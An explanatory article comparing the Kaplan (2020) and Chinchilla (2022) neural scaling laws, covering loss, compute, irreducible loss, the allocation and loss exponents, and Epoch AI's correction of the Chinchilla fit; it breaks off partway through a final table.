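# Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling exponents and the compute cost of approaching minimum loss

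## Loss, compute and the two exponents in dispute

Neural scaling laws are formulas that predict a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of data it trains on and the computation used in training. Researchers find them by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Two studies of language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have been especially influential. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which came mainly from OpenAI, concluded that developers with more computing power should use most of it for larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their study is usually called Chinchilla, after the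 model they built to test this conclusion.

The disagreement was expensive for developers, who, according to Pearce and Song (2024) in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, followed Kaplan in training very large models on comparatively little data, then changed course after Chinchilla. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) still describes the gap as a recurring question, and Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, list Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek among the companies that have used one of Chinchilla's fitting methods.

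### Loss

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its score at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss, L, is the average of these scores over many tokens. It is measured in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and lower is better.

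Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.02 to the correct next token at four successive positions. The scores are 0.69, 0.11, 2.30 and 3.91 nats, and the loss is their average, 1.75. More than half of the total comes from the token with probability 0.02. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

Loss per token also depends on how the text is split into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer and harder predictions, so the loss per token goes up even if the model predicts the text equally well. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of vocabulary to multiply the loss by an overall factor, which would change the constants in their formulas but not the exponents. The two studies used different text and different vocabularies, so their loss values are not directly comparable.

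### Parameters, tokens and compute

Three quantities measure the scale of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, the total number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOPs).

Training compute C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Both studies used transformers, a network design in which most of the computation is matrix multiplication and most parameters are matrix entries. For each token, the forward pass that produces the prediction multiplies each entry by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token.

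Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to lower the loss. This pass uses each matrix in two multiplications rather than one. The first gives the adjustment to the matrix, and the second carries the error signal back to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations per token. Together, the two passes take 6N operations per token, or 6ND over the whole run.

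The formula omits some computation, mainly the part that grows with the length of text the model considers at once (its context). Hoffmann and colleagues did a fuller count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals ranged from 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. An error of that size hardly matters here because the amounts of compute under discussion differ by factors of ten.

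The definition of N matters much more. Kaplan and colleagues excluded embedding parameters, the tables that represent tokens and their positions, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. Pearce and Song attribute much of the disagreement between the studies to this difference, combined with the small size of Kaplan's models.

Because C is roughly 6ND, doubling the parameters on a fixed compute budget means halving the number of training tokens. A model that is too large for its budget stops training too early, and one that is too small runs out of capacity to improve. Training is compute-optimal when the split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for the budget.

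Two DeepMind models show how much the split between parameters and tokens can matter. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal, but Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad test of exam questions, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

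### Power laws

A power law is a relation of the form y = kx^p, where k and p are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k + p log x, so a power law plotted on two logarithmic axes is a straight line whose slope is the exponent p.

The exponent determines how much a given multiple of compute reduces loss, whatever the starting point. If loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is compute, then ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11 percent cut. Cutting the remaining loss by another 11 percent takes ten times as much compute again. With a small exponent, reducing loss substantially therefore requires very large increases in compute, and a modest change in the exponent greatly changes the amount required.

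Under a pure power law, loss falls towards zero as compute C grows. A saturating power law, L = E + kC^−p, adds a constant E, so loss falls towards E instead. On logarithmic axes, its graph flattens as L approaches E, but plotting L − E gives a straight line. Over a limited range, the bend in the graph of L can be too slight to notice, so a good straight-line fit does not show that E is zero.

### Why text has a minimum loss

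No model can predict text perfectly, because the preceding text does not fully determine what comes next. Pearce and Song give the clearest example, the first token of a passage. With no preceding text, a model can at best learn how often each token occurs, which leaves a loss well above zero.

If the next token after some phrase is "tea" 70 percent of the time and "coffee" 30 percent of the time, a model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss (cross-entropy) of 0.611 nats. This is the lowest loss possible, and it equals the entropy of the next token. A model that assigns 50 percent to each has a loss of 0.693. The difference, 0.082, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that cross-entropy always equals entropy plus divergence,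 and that only the divergence depends on the model.

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) called the constant in a fitted scaling law the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. From here on, L is the total loss, E is the minimum, or irreducible, loss, and L − E is the reducible loss, which more compute can still remove according to the fit. If L is 2.2 and E is 1.7, the reducible loss is 0.5, and halving it lowers L only to 1.95.

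Hoffmann and colleagues included a constant for the minimum loss and estimated it at 1.69 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues did not include one. They wrote that their trends would have to level off eventually because language has non-zero entropy, but they saw no sign of this in their data. Later that year, Henighan and colleagues could fit a minimum loss for images and video but not for language, even with results from the largest language models then available.

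E depends on how much preceding text the model may use, as well as on English itself. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, point out that the lowest achievable loss falls as that context grows. How far it falls is unknown. Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and thought that the entropy levelled off at around 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the experiment with language models and found that the loss on ordinary web text was still slowly falling at about 10,000 characters, though poems did seem to reach a plateau. They note that their results are even consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character falls to zero as context grows without limit.

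A model with a fixed context, such as the 1,024 tokens in most of Kaplan's runs, still has a minimum loss, E. But its value depends on the body of text, the vocabulary and the context length. It is also extrapolated, since nobody has trained a model that reaches it.

### The two exponents

Both studies estimate how the compute-optimal model's size and loss change as the compute budget C grows. Each quantity follows a power of C, and the studies disagree on both exponents, so the two disputes are easy to confuse.

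The allocation exponent, a, describes how the best model size, N_opt, grows with the compute budget, C, in the relation N_opt ∝ C^a. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods and found 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Since C ≈ 6ND, the best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). For a budget a thousand times larger, Kaplan's exponent implies a model about 155 times larger and only 6.5 times as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.50, both grow about 32 times.

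The loss exponent, γ (gamma), is the power at which loss falls as compute increases, provided the compute is allocated optimally. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.057 in runs with a fixed batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates) and 0.050 after adjusting for more efficient batches, and they recommended the second for predictions. For Chinchilla, Pearce and Song calculate 0.155 from Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit and 0.178 from Besiroglu and colleagues' 2024 correction. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that an exponent fixed at one sixth, or 0.167, also matches the Chinchilla data closely.

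| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation exponent (a) | 0.73 | about 0.50 |
| Loss exponent (γ) | 0.050 | 0.155 to 0.178 |
| What γ applies to | total loss, L | reducible loss, L − E |
| Parameters in N | non-embedding only | all |

Neither exponent can be calculated from the other alone. In Chinchilla's formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, α governs the gain from more parameters and β the gain from more data. Minimising the loss for a fixed compute budget gives a = β/(α + β), the exponent for how the optimal parameter count grows with compute, and γ = αβ/(α + β), the exponent for how fast the loss falls towards E. If α and β are both 0.34, a is 0.5 and γ is 0.17. If both are doubled, a is still 0.5 but γ is 0.34, so the best division of the budget is the same but extra compute brings the loss down much faster. Settling whether a is 0.73 or 0.50 would therefore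 not determine how fast the loss falls.

The loss exponents in the third row of the table differ threefold, which is not in itself a contradiction because Kaplan's describes the decline of total loss and Chinchilla's the decline of reducible loss, the part above the minimum E. If E is 1.69 nats, a model with a loss of 2.69 has exactly 1 nat of reducible loss. Suppose compute increases tenfold, and ignore that the studies used different text. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, the total loss falls by 11 percent, to 2.40. With Chinchilla's 0.155, the reducible loss falls by 30 percent, to 0.70, which brings the total to 2.39, so the two laws give nearly the same result at this point on the curve.

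The two laws eventually diverge. After four tenfold increases in compute, the pure power law gives a loss of 1.70, while the saturating law gives 1.93. A fifth increase takes the pure power law below the supposed minimum of 1.69, which the saturating law never reaches. The two laws are much harder to tell apart within the range of actual experiments. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and reports that a pure power law fitted to Chinchilla's own results gives an exponent of about 0.05, the same as Kaplan's.

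One way to measure how much compute it takes to approach the minimum loss is to count the orders of magnitude of compute each fit requires to halve the loss that training can still remove. The two numbers may not be comparable, because the removable loss is all of the loss in Kaplan's fit but only the part above E in Chinchilla's.

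## How Kaplan et al. fitted their exponents in 2020

Kaplan et al. released their study on 23 January 2020, four months before OpenAI described GPT-3. Their largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, so their predictions for larger compute budgets are extrapolations.

### The experiment

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The collection contained 22.9 billion tokens, of which they held back 660 million for testing. The smallest model had 768 non-embedding parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion.

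Most runs lasted 250,000 steps (updates to the parameters) with a batch of 524,288 (2¹⁹) tokens, for a total of 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose steadily over the first 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. The initial rise, called the warmup, used 1.6 billion tokens, which later work found to be too many for the small models.

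Kaplan and colleagues tracked the loss throughout each long training run instead of training a separate model for each compute budget. They calculated the compute used up to each point as 6NBS, where B is the batch size in tokens and S is the number of steps. Then, for each amount of compute, they picked the model with the lowest loss.

On these raw readings, the lowest loss fell as C^−0.057 and the best model size grew as C^0.88. Kaplan and colleagues later recommended a model-size exponent of 0.73, which is much better known than 0.88. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce the 0.88 first in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*.

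### Laws for size, data and training time

Two of the fitted laws describe what happens when only one resource is scarce. If the model is small but has ample data and trains to convergence (until the loss stops improving), then

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

If the model is large but the data is limited, then

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.

To fit the data law, Kaplan and colleagues trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of WebText2 and ended each run when the test loss stopped falling. The laws for parameters and data are both pure power laws. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 percent, and doubling the data cuts it by about 6 percent.

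Another law describes training time when data is plentiful:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (S_c / S)^α_S,

where α_N is about 0.076, α_S is about 0.76 and S_c is about 2,100 steps. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach if it trained forever, and the second is the extra loss from stopping early. S here is an adjusted count, the number of steps the run would have needed with very large batches. For a model with 100 million parameters, the fit gives a first term of 2.80 nats. The second term is 0.31 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000, so the total falls from 3.11 to 2.86.

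Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a joint law for N and D to find how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means learning patterns in its training text that do not carry over to new text. They found that data should grow as N^0.74, so a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data.

Kaplan et al. had no theory that explained any of these laws. Their evidence was that the laws fitted the data well over a wide range, and better than alternatives such as a logarithm.

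### Why they left out embeddings

Kaplan et al. also had an empirical reason for counting only non-embedding parameters. They trained models of very different shapes, including ones with 6 wide layers and 207 narrow ones, nearly to convergence and plotted loss against size. Models with different numbers of layers followed different curves when the count included embeddings, but nearly all fell on a single curve when it excluded them. The exceptions had fewer than two layers or extreme proportions.

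The embedding table has a row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, and each row is as long as the model is wide. The 6-layer model, with a width of 4,288, therefore has about 220 million embedding parameters, while the 207-layer model, with a width of 768, has about 39 million. Without embeddings, the two models are similar in size, with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters respectively. If the extra embeddings do little for the loss, counting them makes the wide model look worse for its size than it is.

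This evidence came from models trained nearly to convergence, so it supports leaving embeddings out of L(N) but does not show that one can ignore them when dividing up a compute budget. Embeddings make up 94 percent of the parameters in a model with two layers of width 128, but only about 5 percent in the largest models in the study. Leaving them out therefore distorts the parameter counts of small models far more than those of large ones, and Pearce and Song later found that this raises the allocation exponent.

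### Correcting for batch size

The raw exponents came from runs that nearly all used the same batch size, which was wasteful for some of them. Each training step averages the adjustments computed from all the tokens in the batch. If the batch is small, the average is noisy, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed. Once the average is precise, adding more tokens mostly wastes compute. The critical batch size, B_crit, marks the transition between these two cases. Training at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens.

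Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size and found that it depended on the loss a model had reached, and not directly on the model's size:

B_crit = (2 × 10⁸ tokens) / L^(1/α_B), with α_B about 0.21.

As the loss falls, useful batches get larger. The correction then estimates how much compute each run would have needed with very small batches:

C_min = C / (1 + B / B_crit).

With B fixed at 524,288 tokens, these formulas give the following values.

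| Loss reached (nats per token) | Critical batch size (tokens) | C divided by C_min |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94,000 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 272,000 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1,070,000 | 1.5 |

Runs that reached a loss of 5 had used 6.6 times the minimum compute, while those that reached 3 had used 1.5 times the minimum. The correction therefore reduces the compute estimates for small runs by a much larger factor than those for large runs.

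The correction changes both exponents. Under the raw law, reducing the loss from 5 to 3 takes about 7,800 times as much compute, or 3.89 orders of magnitude. The correction divides the compute needed to reach a loss of 5 by 6.6 and the compute needed to reach 3 by 1.5, so the ratio rises to about 34,000, or 4.54 orders of magnitude. The loss exponent is the logarithm of the ratio of losses (0.222 for 5 to 3) divided by the orders of magnitude of compute, so it falls from 0.222/3.89 = 0.057 to 0.222/4.54 = 0.049.

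The allocation exponent falls in the same proportion, from 0.88 to about 0.75. At any given loss, the correction divides every model's compute by the same factor, so the same model still reaches that loss with the least compute. The same growth in model size now spans more orders of magnitude of compute, which lowers the exponent.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted new lines to the corrected data and got exponents of 0.050 for the loss and 0.73 for model size, close to these rough figures. But they were not especially confident in the formula for B_crit at losses far outside the range they had tested.

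### Deriving the exponents from the training curves

The law for training time offers another route to the same exponents. Suppose the budget C = 6NBS is fixed. Making the model 1 percent larger means training it for about 1 percent fewer steps. The size term in L(N, S) then shrinks by α_N percent, and the early-stopping term grows by α_S percent. At the best split the two changes cancel out:

α_N × (size term) = α_S × (early-stopping term).

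Since α_N is a tenth of α_S, the early-stopping term is a tenth of the size term. A compute-optimal run should therefore stop when its loss is still about 10 percent above the lowest loss the model could eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues compared this with stopping at 2 percent, which they took to be typical practice. The compute-optimal run reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times as large but 65 percent less compute.

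Because the two terms stay in proportion, each is a constant share of the total loss. Reaching a lower L therefore requires N to grow as L^(−1/α_N) and S to grow as L^(−1/α_S), while the critical batch size grows as L^(−1/α_B). Compute is proportional to the product of the three:

C ∝ N × B × S ∝ L^−(1/α_N + 1/α_B + 1/α_S).

Solving for L gives a power law, L ∝ C^−γ, with

γ = 1 / (1/α_S + 1/α_B + 1/α_N) = 1 / (1.32 + 4.76 + 13.16) = 0.052.

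Kaplan and colleagues give 0.052 in their appendix and 0.054 in their main text. The published constants support 0.052, and both values are close to the 0.050 they fitted directly.

Since N grows as L^(−1/α_N), it grows with compute as C^(γ/α_N), so the allocation exponent is γ/α_N. This gives 0.71 if γ is 0.054 and 0.68 if it is 0.052, compared with the fitted 0.73. The agreement shows that the laws are consistent with each other, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because both calculations use the same training runs and the same batch-size correction.

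The fitted exponents for model size, batch size and steps are 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03. With a billion times as much compute, the best model would be 3.7 million times as large. It would train with batches about 140 times as large, for fewer than twice as many steps. Kaplan et al. therefore advised spending most additional compute on larger models.

The best model size is hard to measure precisely, however. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. A small error in the measured loss can therefore shift the apparent best size considerably.

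### Where the laws contradict each other

Besides noting that the loss must level off eventually, Kaplan and colleagues showed that their own laws could not all hold indefinitely. They measured compute in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. In these units, the corrected law for loss is

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050.

Under their allocation, the number of training tokens grows only as about C^0.27. The data law, L(D), gives the lowest loss that any model can reach with a given number of tokens. The lowest loss the data allows therefore falls only as about C^−0.03, while L(C) falls as C^−0.050. L(C) starts higher but falls faster, so the two lines must cross. Beyond the crossing, a model would have to learn more from a single pass through its data than L(D) allows any model to learn from that data in any number of passes. The blogger nostalgebraist explains the contradiction this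 way in *the scaling inconsistency* (2020).

Overfitting leads to the same problem. To avoid it, data must grow as N^0.74, which is about C^0.54 under the same allocation. That exponent is twice the one at which the data actually grows.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the crossing occurs at about 10⁴ petaflop-days, with a model of 10¹² parameters, 10¹² training tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. That is 8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, and Chinchilla was trained two years later with about two thirds of that compute. They warned that the figures could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the exact exponents.

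The published constants support this warning. Kaplan and colleagues give two slightly different formulas for how data grows with compute. With D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27, the lines cross at about 11,000 petaflop-days and 1.67 nats. With D = 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26, they cross at about 106,000 petaflop-days and 1.49 nats. Changing one exponent by 0.01 and one constant by a factor of two changes the compute at the crossing almost tenfold.

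The safest conclusion, which Kaplan and colleagues called the most obvious, is that at least one of the laws fails at or before this point. They also conjectured, more boldly, that if models cannot usefully grow further without a different supply of data, they may have already extracted all the reliable information in text. In that case, 1.7 nats per token would be a rough estimate of the entropy of text, which is the minimum loss. At WebText2's average of 4.3 characters per token, that is about 0.57 bits per character.

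The 2020 estimate is very close to Hoffmann and colleagues' minimum loss of 1.69. The match means little, because losses from the two studies are not directly comparable and the 2020 estimate could as easily have been 1.5.

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues, a team that included Kaplan, found the same contradiction in models of small images and suggested a different explanation. Larger models learn more from each token (or, for images, each pixel), so once models are large enough, a single pass through the data extracts nearly everything they can learn from it. Beyond that size, loss can fall no faster than the data law predicts, and the best split of compute should shift towards more data. On this view, the crossing marks a change in how to train models and does not provide an estimate of the entropy of text. They presented this as a plausible but untested hypothesis.

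Kaplan and colleagues anticipated the idea of measuring loss from a floor above zero. They imagined adding random tokens to every passage, which would raise the loss by a constant that no model could remove. A model's distance from that floor would then be more meaningful than its total loss, and even a small reduction in that distance might reflect a large improvement in the model.

### GPT-3 and the pure power law

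In May 2020, OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) tested the trend on much larger models. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the largest being GPT-3, and added six very small ones to the plot. They again left embeddings out of the parameter and compute counts. The power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. Their fit was L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, again with no term for a minimum loss.

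Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 3,600 petaflop-days. A pure power law therefore still fit well at roughly a third of the compute where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to break down. Their estimate had a tenfold uncertainty, so this neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

Brown and colleagues cited the Kaplan study as their reason for training large models on relatively few tokens, but they did not follow its formula exactly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts the allocation law to FLOPs as N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73, which gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens for GPT-3's budget.

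DeepMind's December 2021 report on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models*, showed a clearer departure from the straight line. On many test sets, loss followed a power law in model size from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, but the 280-billion-parameter Gopher deviated noticeably from it. DeepMind could not tell whether the power law was failing at that scale or Gopher had trained for too short a time. For GPT-4, OpenAI itself stopped using the pure power law. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, it predicted the model's final loss by fitting a formula with an irreducible constant to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

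## How the Chinchilla exponents were fitted and corrected

Kaplan's team trained nearly all its models on the same long schedule and measured the loss during training. Hoffmann and colleagues planned a separate training length for each run and fitted a formula with a minimum loss above zero. They estimated the allocation exponent in three ways. Only one also yields a loss exponent, and it contained an error that nobody outside DeepMind explained for two years.

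### The 2022 experiment

DeepMind trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens from MassiveText, its collection of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles. No run completed a full pass through the collection, so the training loss was a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss throughout.

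Most of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had more than 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. In each of Hoffmann's runs, the learning rate fell tenfold along a cosine curve whose length matched the planned number of tokens. The final loss was clearly worse when the curve was more than 25 percent longer than the run. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this mismatch as one reason Kaplan's allocation exponent was higher.

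### Three estimates of the allocation exponent

The method closest to Kaplan's uses whole training curves. DeepMind trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times at each size, with run lengths that spanned a 16-fold range. At each of 1,500 compute levels, the researchers recorded the model size and token count of the run with the lowest loss. A power law fitted to these points gave a = 0.50. The lowest-loss points all lay in the last 15 percent of their runs, when the learning rate had almost finished falling.

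In another method, DeepMind fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and trained models of many sizes at each, giving each model just enough tokens to use up the budget. For each budget, final loss plotted against the logarithm of model size forms a U-shaped curve, with higher loss for models that are too small or too large. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve, took its lowest point as the best model size for that budget, and fitted a power law to the nine best sizes, which gave a = 0.49. The same method gave 0.50 on C4, a collection of web text, and 0.53 on computer code from GitHub.

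The parametric method fits one formula to the final losses of all these runs and derives the best split from it, giving a = 0.46.

| Method | a | Middle 80 percent of resampled estimates | Compute at which a trillion parameters is optimal | Tokens for that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs | 21 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs | 27 trillion |
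| Parametric formula | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs | 94 trillion |

A gap of 0.04 between exponents makes a substantial difference over several orders of magnitude of compute. The parametric formula requires more than four times as much compute as the training-curve method before a trillion-parameter model is worth training. Its range of estimates is also oddly narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues wrongly attributed the lower exponent to a slight curvature in the data, combined with a fitting procedure that gave little weight to runs with small budgets.

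### The test against Gopher

For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods put the best model size at 40 to 70 billion parameters, far below Gopher's 280 billion. DeepMind built Chinchilla with 70 billion. Besides scoring higher on exams, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of the Pile (a public collection of varied text) that DeepMind tested. On ordinary web pages, for example, its loss was 0.667 bits per byte, compared with Gopher's 0.691. On 62 varied tasks from BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4 percent, and Chinchilla did worse on only four.

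Some of this improvement may come from something other than the better split between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. Its training also used a newer optimizer, AdamW, and kept a higher-precision copy of the parameters. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss.

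A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the split between model size and training data. For 10²¹ FLOPs, the optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion under the training-curve method. DeepMind trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

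These comparisons are good evidence against Kaplan's allocation at the budgets DeepMind tried, but they are too coarse to distinguish an exponent of 0.46 from one of 0.50. Because each comparison holds compute roughly fixed, neither tests how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The study's estimate of that rate comes from its formula.

### The parametric law

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

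E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even if the model trained perfectly. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The formula assumes that these two losses add up. More data cannot lower the loss of a model with N parameters below E + A/N^α.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave a loose theoretical argument for this form. Theory suggests that the parameter term should shrink as N^−0.5 for simple two-layer networks, and the data term can shrink no faster than D^−0.5 in the worst case for the kind of training they used. Their fitted exponents were lower, at α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The other published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

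The Chinchilla paper fitted the five parameters of its loss formula by comparing the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses. It scored the differences with the Huber function, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly once an error exceeds 0.001. This keeps a few unusual runs from dominating the fit. The L-BFGS optimizer then searched for the parameter values with the lowest score, starting from each of 4,500 combinations of initial guesses.

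### Deriving the two exponents

Suppose the budget C is fixed. Then D = C/(6N), and the loss depends only on N:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β.

A larger model shrinks the parameter term but leaves fewer tokens, which raises the data term. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives the condition for the best split:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

At this point, making the model 1 percent larger saves as much loss as the matching 1 percent cut in tokens adds. Substituting D = C/(6N) again and solving for N gives

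N_opt = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The optimal number of parameters therefore grows as compute to the power a = β/(α + β), and the optimal number of tokens as compute to the power α/(α + β). A high β favours larger models because it makes the data term shrink quickly as tokens are added. A modest increase in tokens is then enough to keep the data term in balance with the parameter term, so more of the new compute can go to parameters.

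The loss exponent follows directly. Since N_opt grows as C^(β/(α+β)), the parameter term A/N^α falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term falls at exactly the same rate, because D_opt grows as C^(α/(α+β)) and the formula raises it to the power −β. The whole reducible loss therefore follows one power law:

L − E ∝ C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β).

Equivalently, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so γ is always smaller than both α and β, and raising the smaller of the two increases γ most. Kaplan's exponents also combine through reciprocals, with an extra term for batch size.

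A and B set the constant in front of each power law and do not appear in either exponent. They still strongly affect how large a model to train at a particular budget.

### Rebuilding the data from a figure

DeepMind did not publish the losses of its individual runs, but its paper included a scatter plot with a coloured dot for each model. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the AI research organisation Epoch AI recovered the data from this plot. Each dot's position in the plot's file gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss.

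The colour scale has 256 shades, so the recovered losses are precise only to about 0.01 nats. The vertical axis lacks tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to assume that each model size was level with its printed label. They recovered 245 of more than 400 runs. Five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, up to 70 percent above those of models with similar compute. The researchers excluded these five from their main fit, which applied DeepMind's fitting method to the other 240.

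The new fit differed from the published law. Its uncertainty estimate comes from refitting the formula to 4,000 random samples of the 240 runs, with repeats allowed within each sample.

| Quantity | Original fit | Corrected fit | Standard error of corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
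| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| γ | 0.155 | 0.178 | not given |

The differences in E and β are far too large to be due to chance, but those in A, B and α could be. Nearly all of the rise in γ comes from β. Changing β alone would raise γ from 0.155 to 0.176, while changing α alone would raise it only to 0.157.

### Rounding and early stopping

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit of the published law to two mistakes, one of which was rounding. DeepMind's paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in the paper's source file gives 0.2849. The small difference matters because β is the exponent on D, the number of training tokens, which is very large. For 100 billion tokens, rounding β makes the data term 13 percent too large, which raises the predicted loss by about 0.04 nats.

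Rounding explains most of the visible misfit. The log-likelihood (higher is better) is 562 for the rounded law, 838 for the unrounded law and 880 for the corrected law. But rounding hardly affects the exponents. The rounded values give γ = 0.154, the figure in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, and the unrounded values give 0.155.

The original exponents were off because the optimizer, L-BFGS, stopped too early. An optimizer usually stops when its progress or the slope of the objective falls below a preset threshold. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of adding them up, which didn't change the best-fit values but made the objective hundreds of times smaller. The errors were already tiny, because the Huber function turns a 1 percent error in the loss into a score of about 0.00001. With numbers this small, L-BFGS met its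 stopping threshold before it reached the best fit.

Early stopping also explains why the range for a, from 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow. Each time Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the law to resampled data, the optimizer barely moved from its starting point, so the estimates were nearly the same. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80 percent interval about 50 times as wide and calculated that a range as narrow as Hoffmann and colleagues' would have required around 600,000 training runs.

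After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed the averaging problem on Twitter. Without his confirmation, readers could have blamed the discrepancy on the replication's data, which was read from the colours in a figure and lacked some of the original runs.

By then, the original values were widely used. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies that used them to weigh the cost of training a model against the cost of running it, or its loss against the carbon footprint of its training. They also mention a blog post by nostalgebraist that used the values to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of text. Some of Epoch AI's own forecasts had also relied on them.

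### Why the refit restores 20 tokens per parameter

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a popular rule of thumb. The training-curve and fixed-budget methods supported this ratio, but Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the original parametric law implied about 70.

The two versions of the law break down the losses of DeepMind's large models as follows, in nats per token. Rounding accounts for differences of 0.001 in the totals.

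| | Gopher, original fit | Chinchilla, original fit | Gopher, corrected fit | Chinchilla, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum loss, E | 1.693 | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
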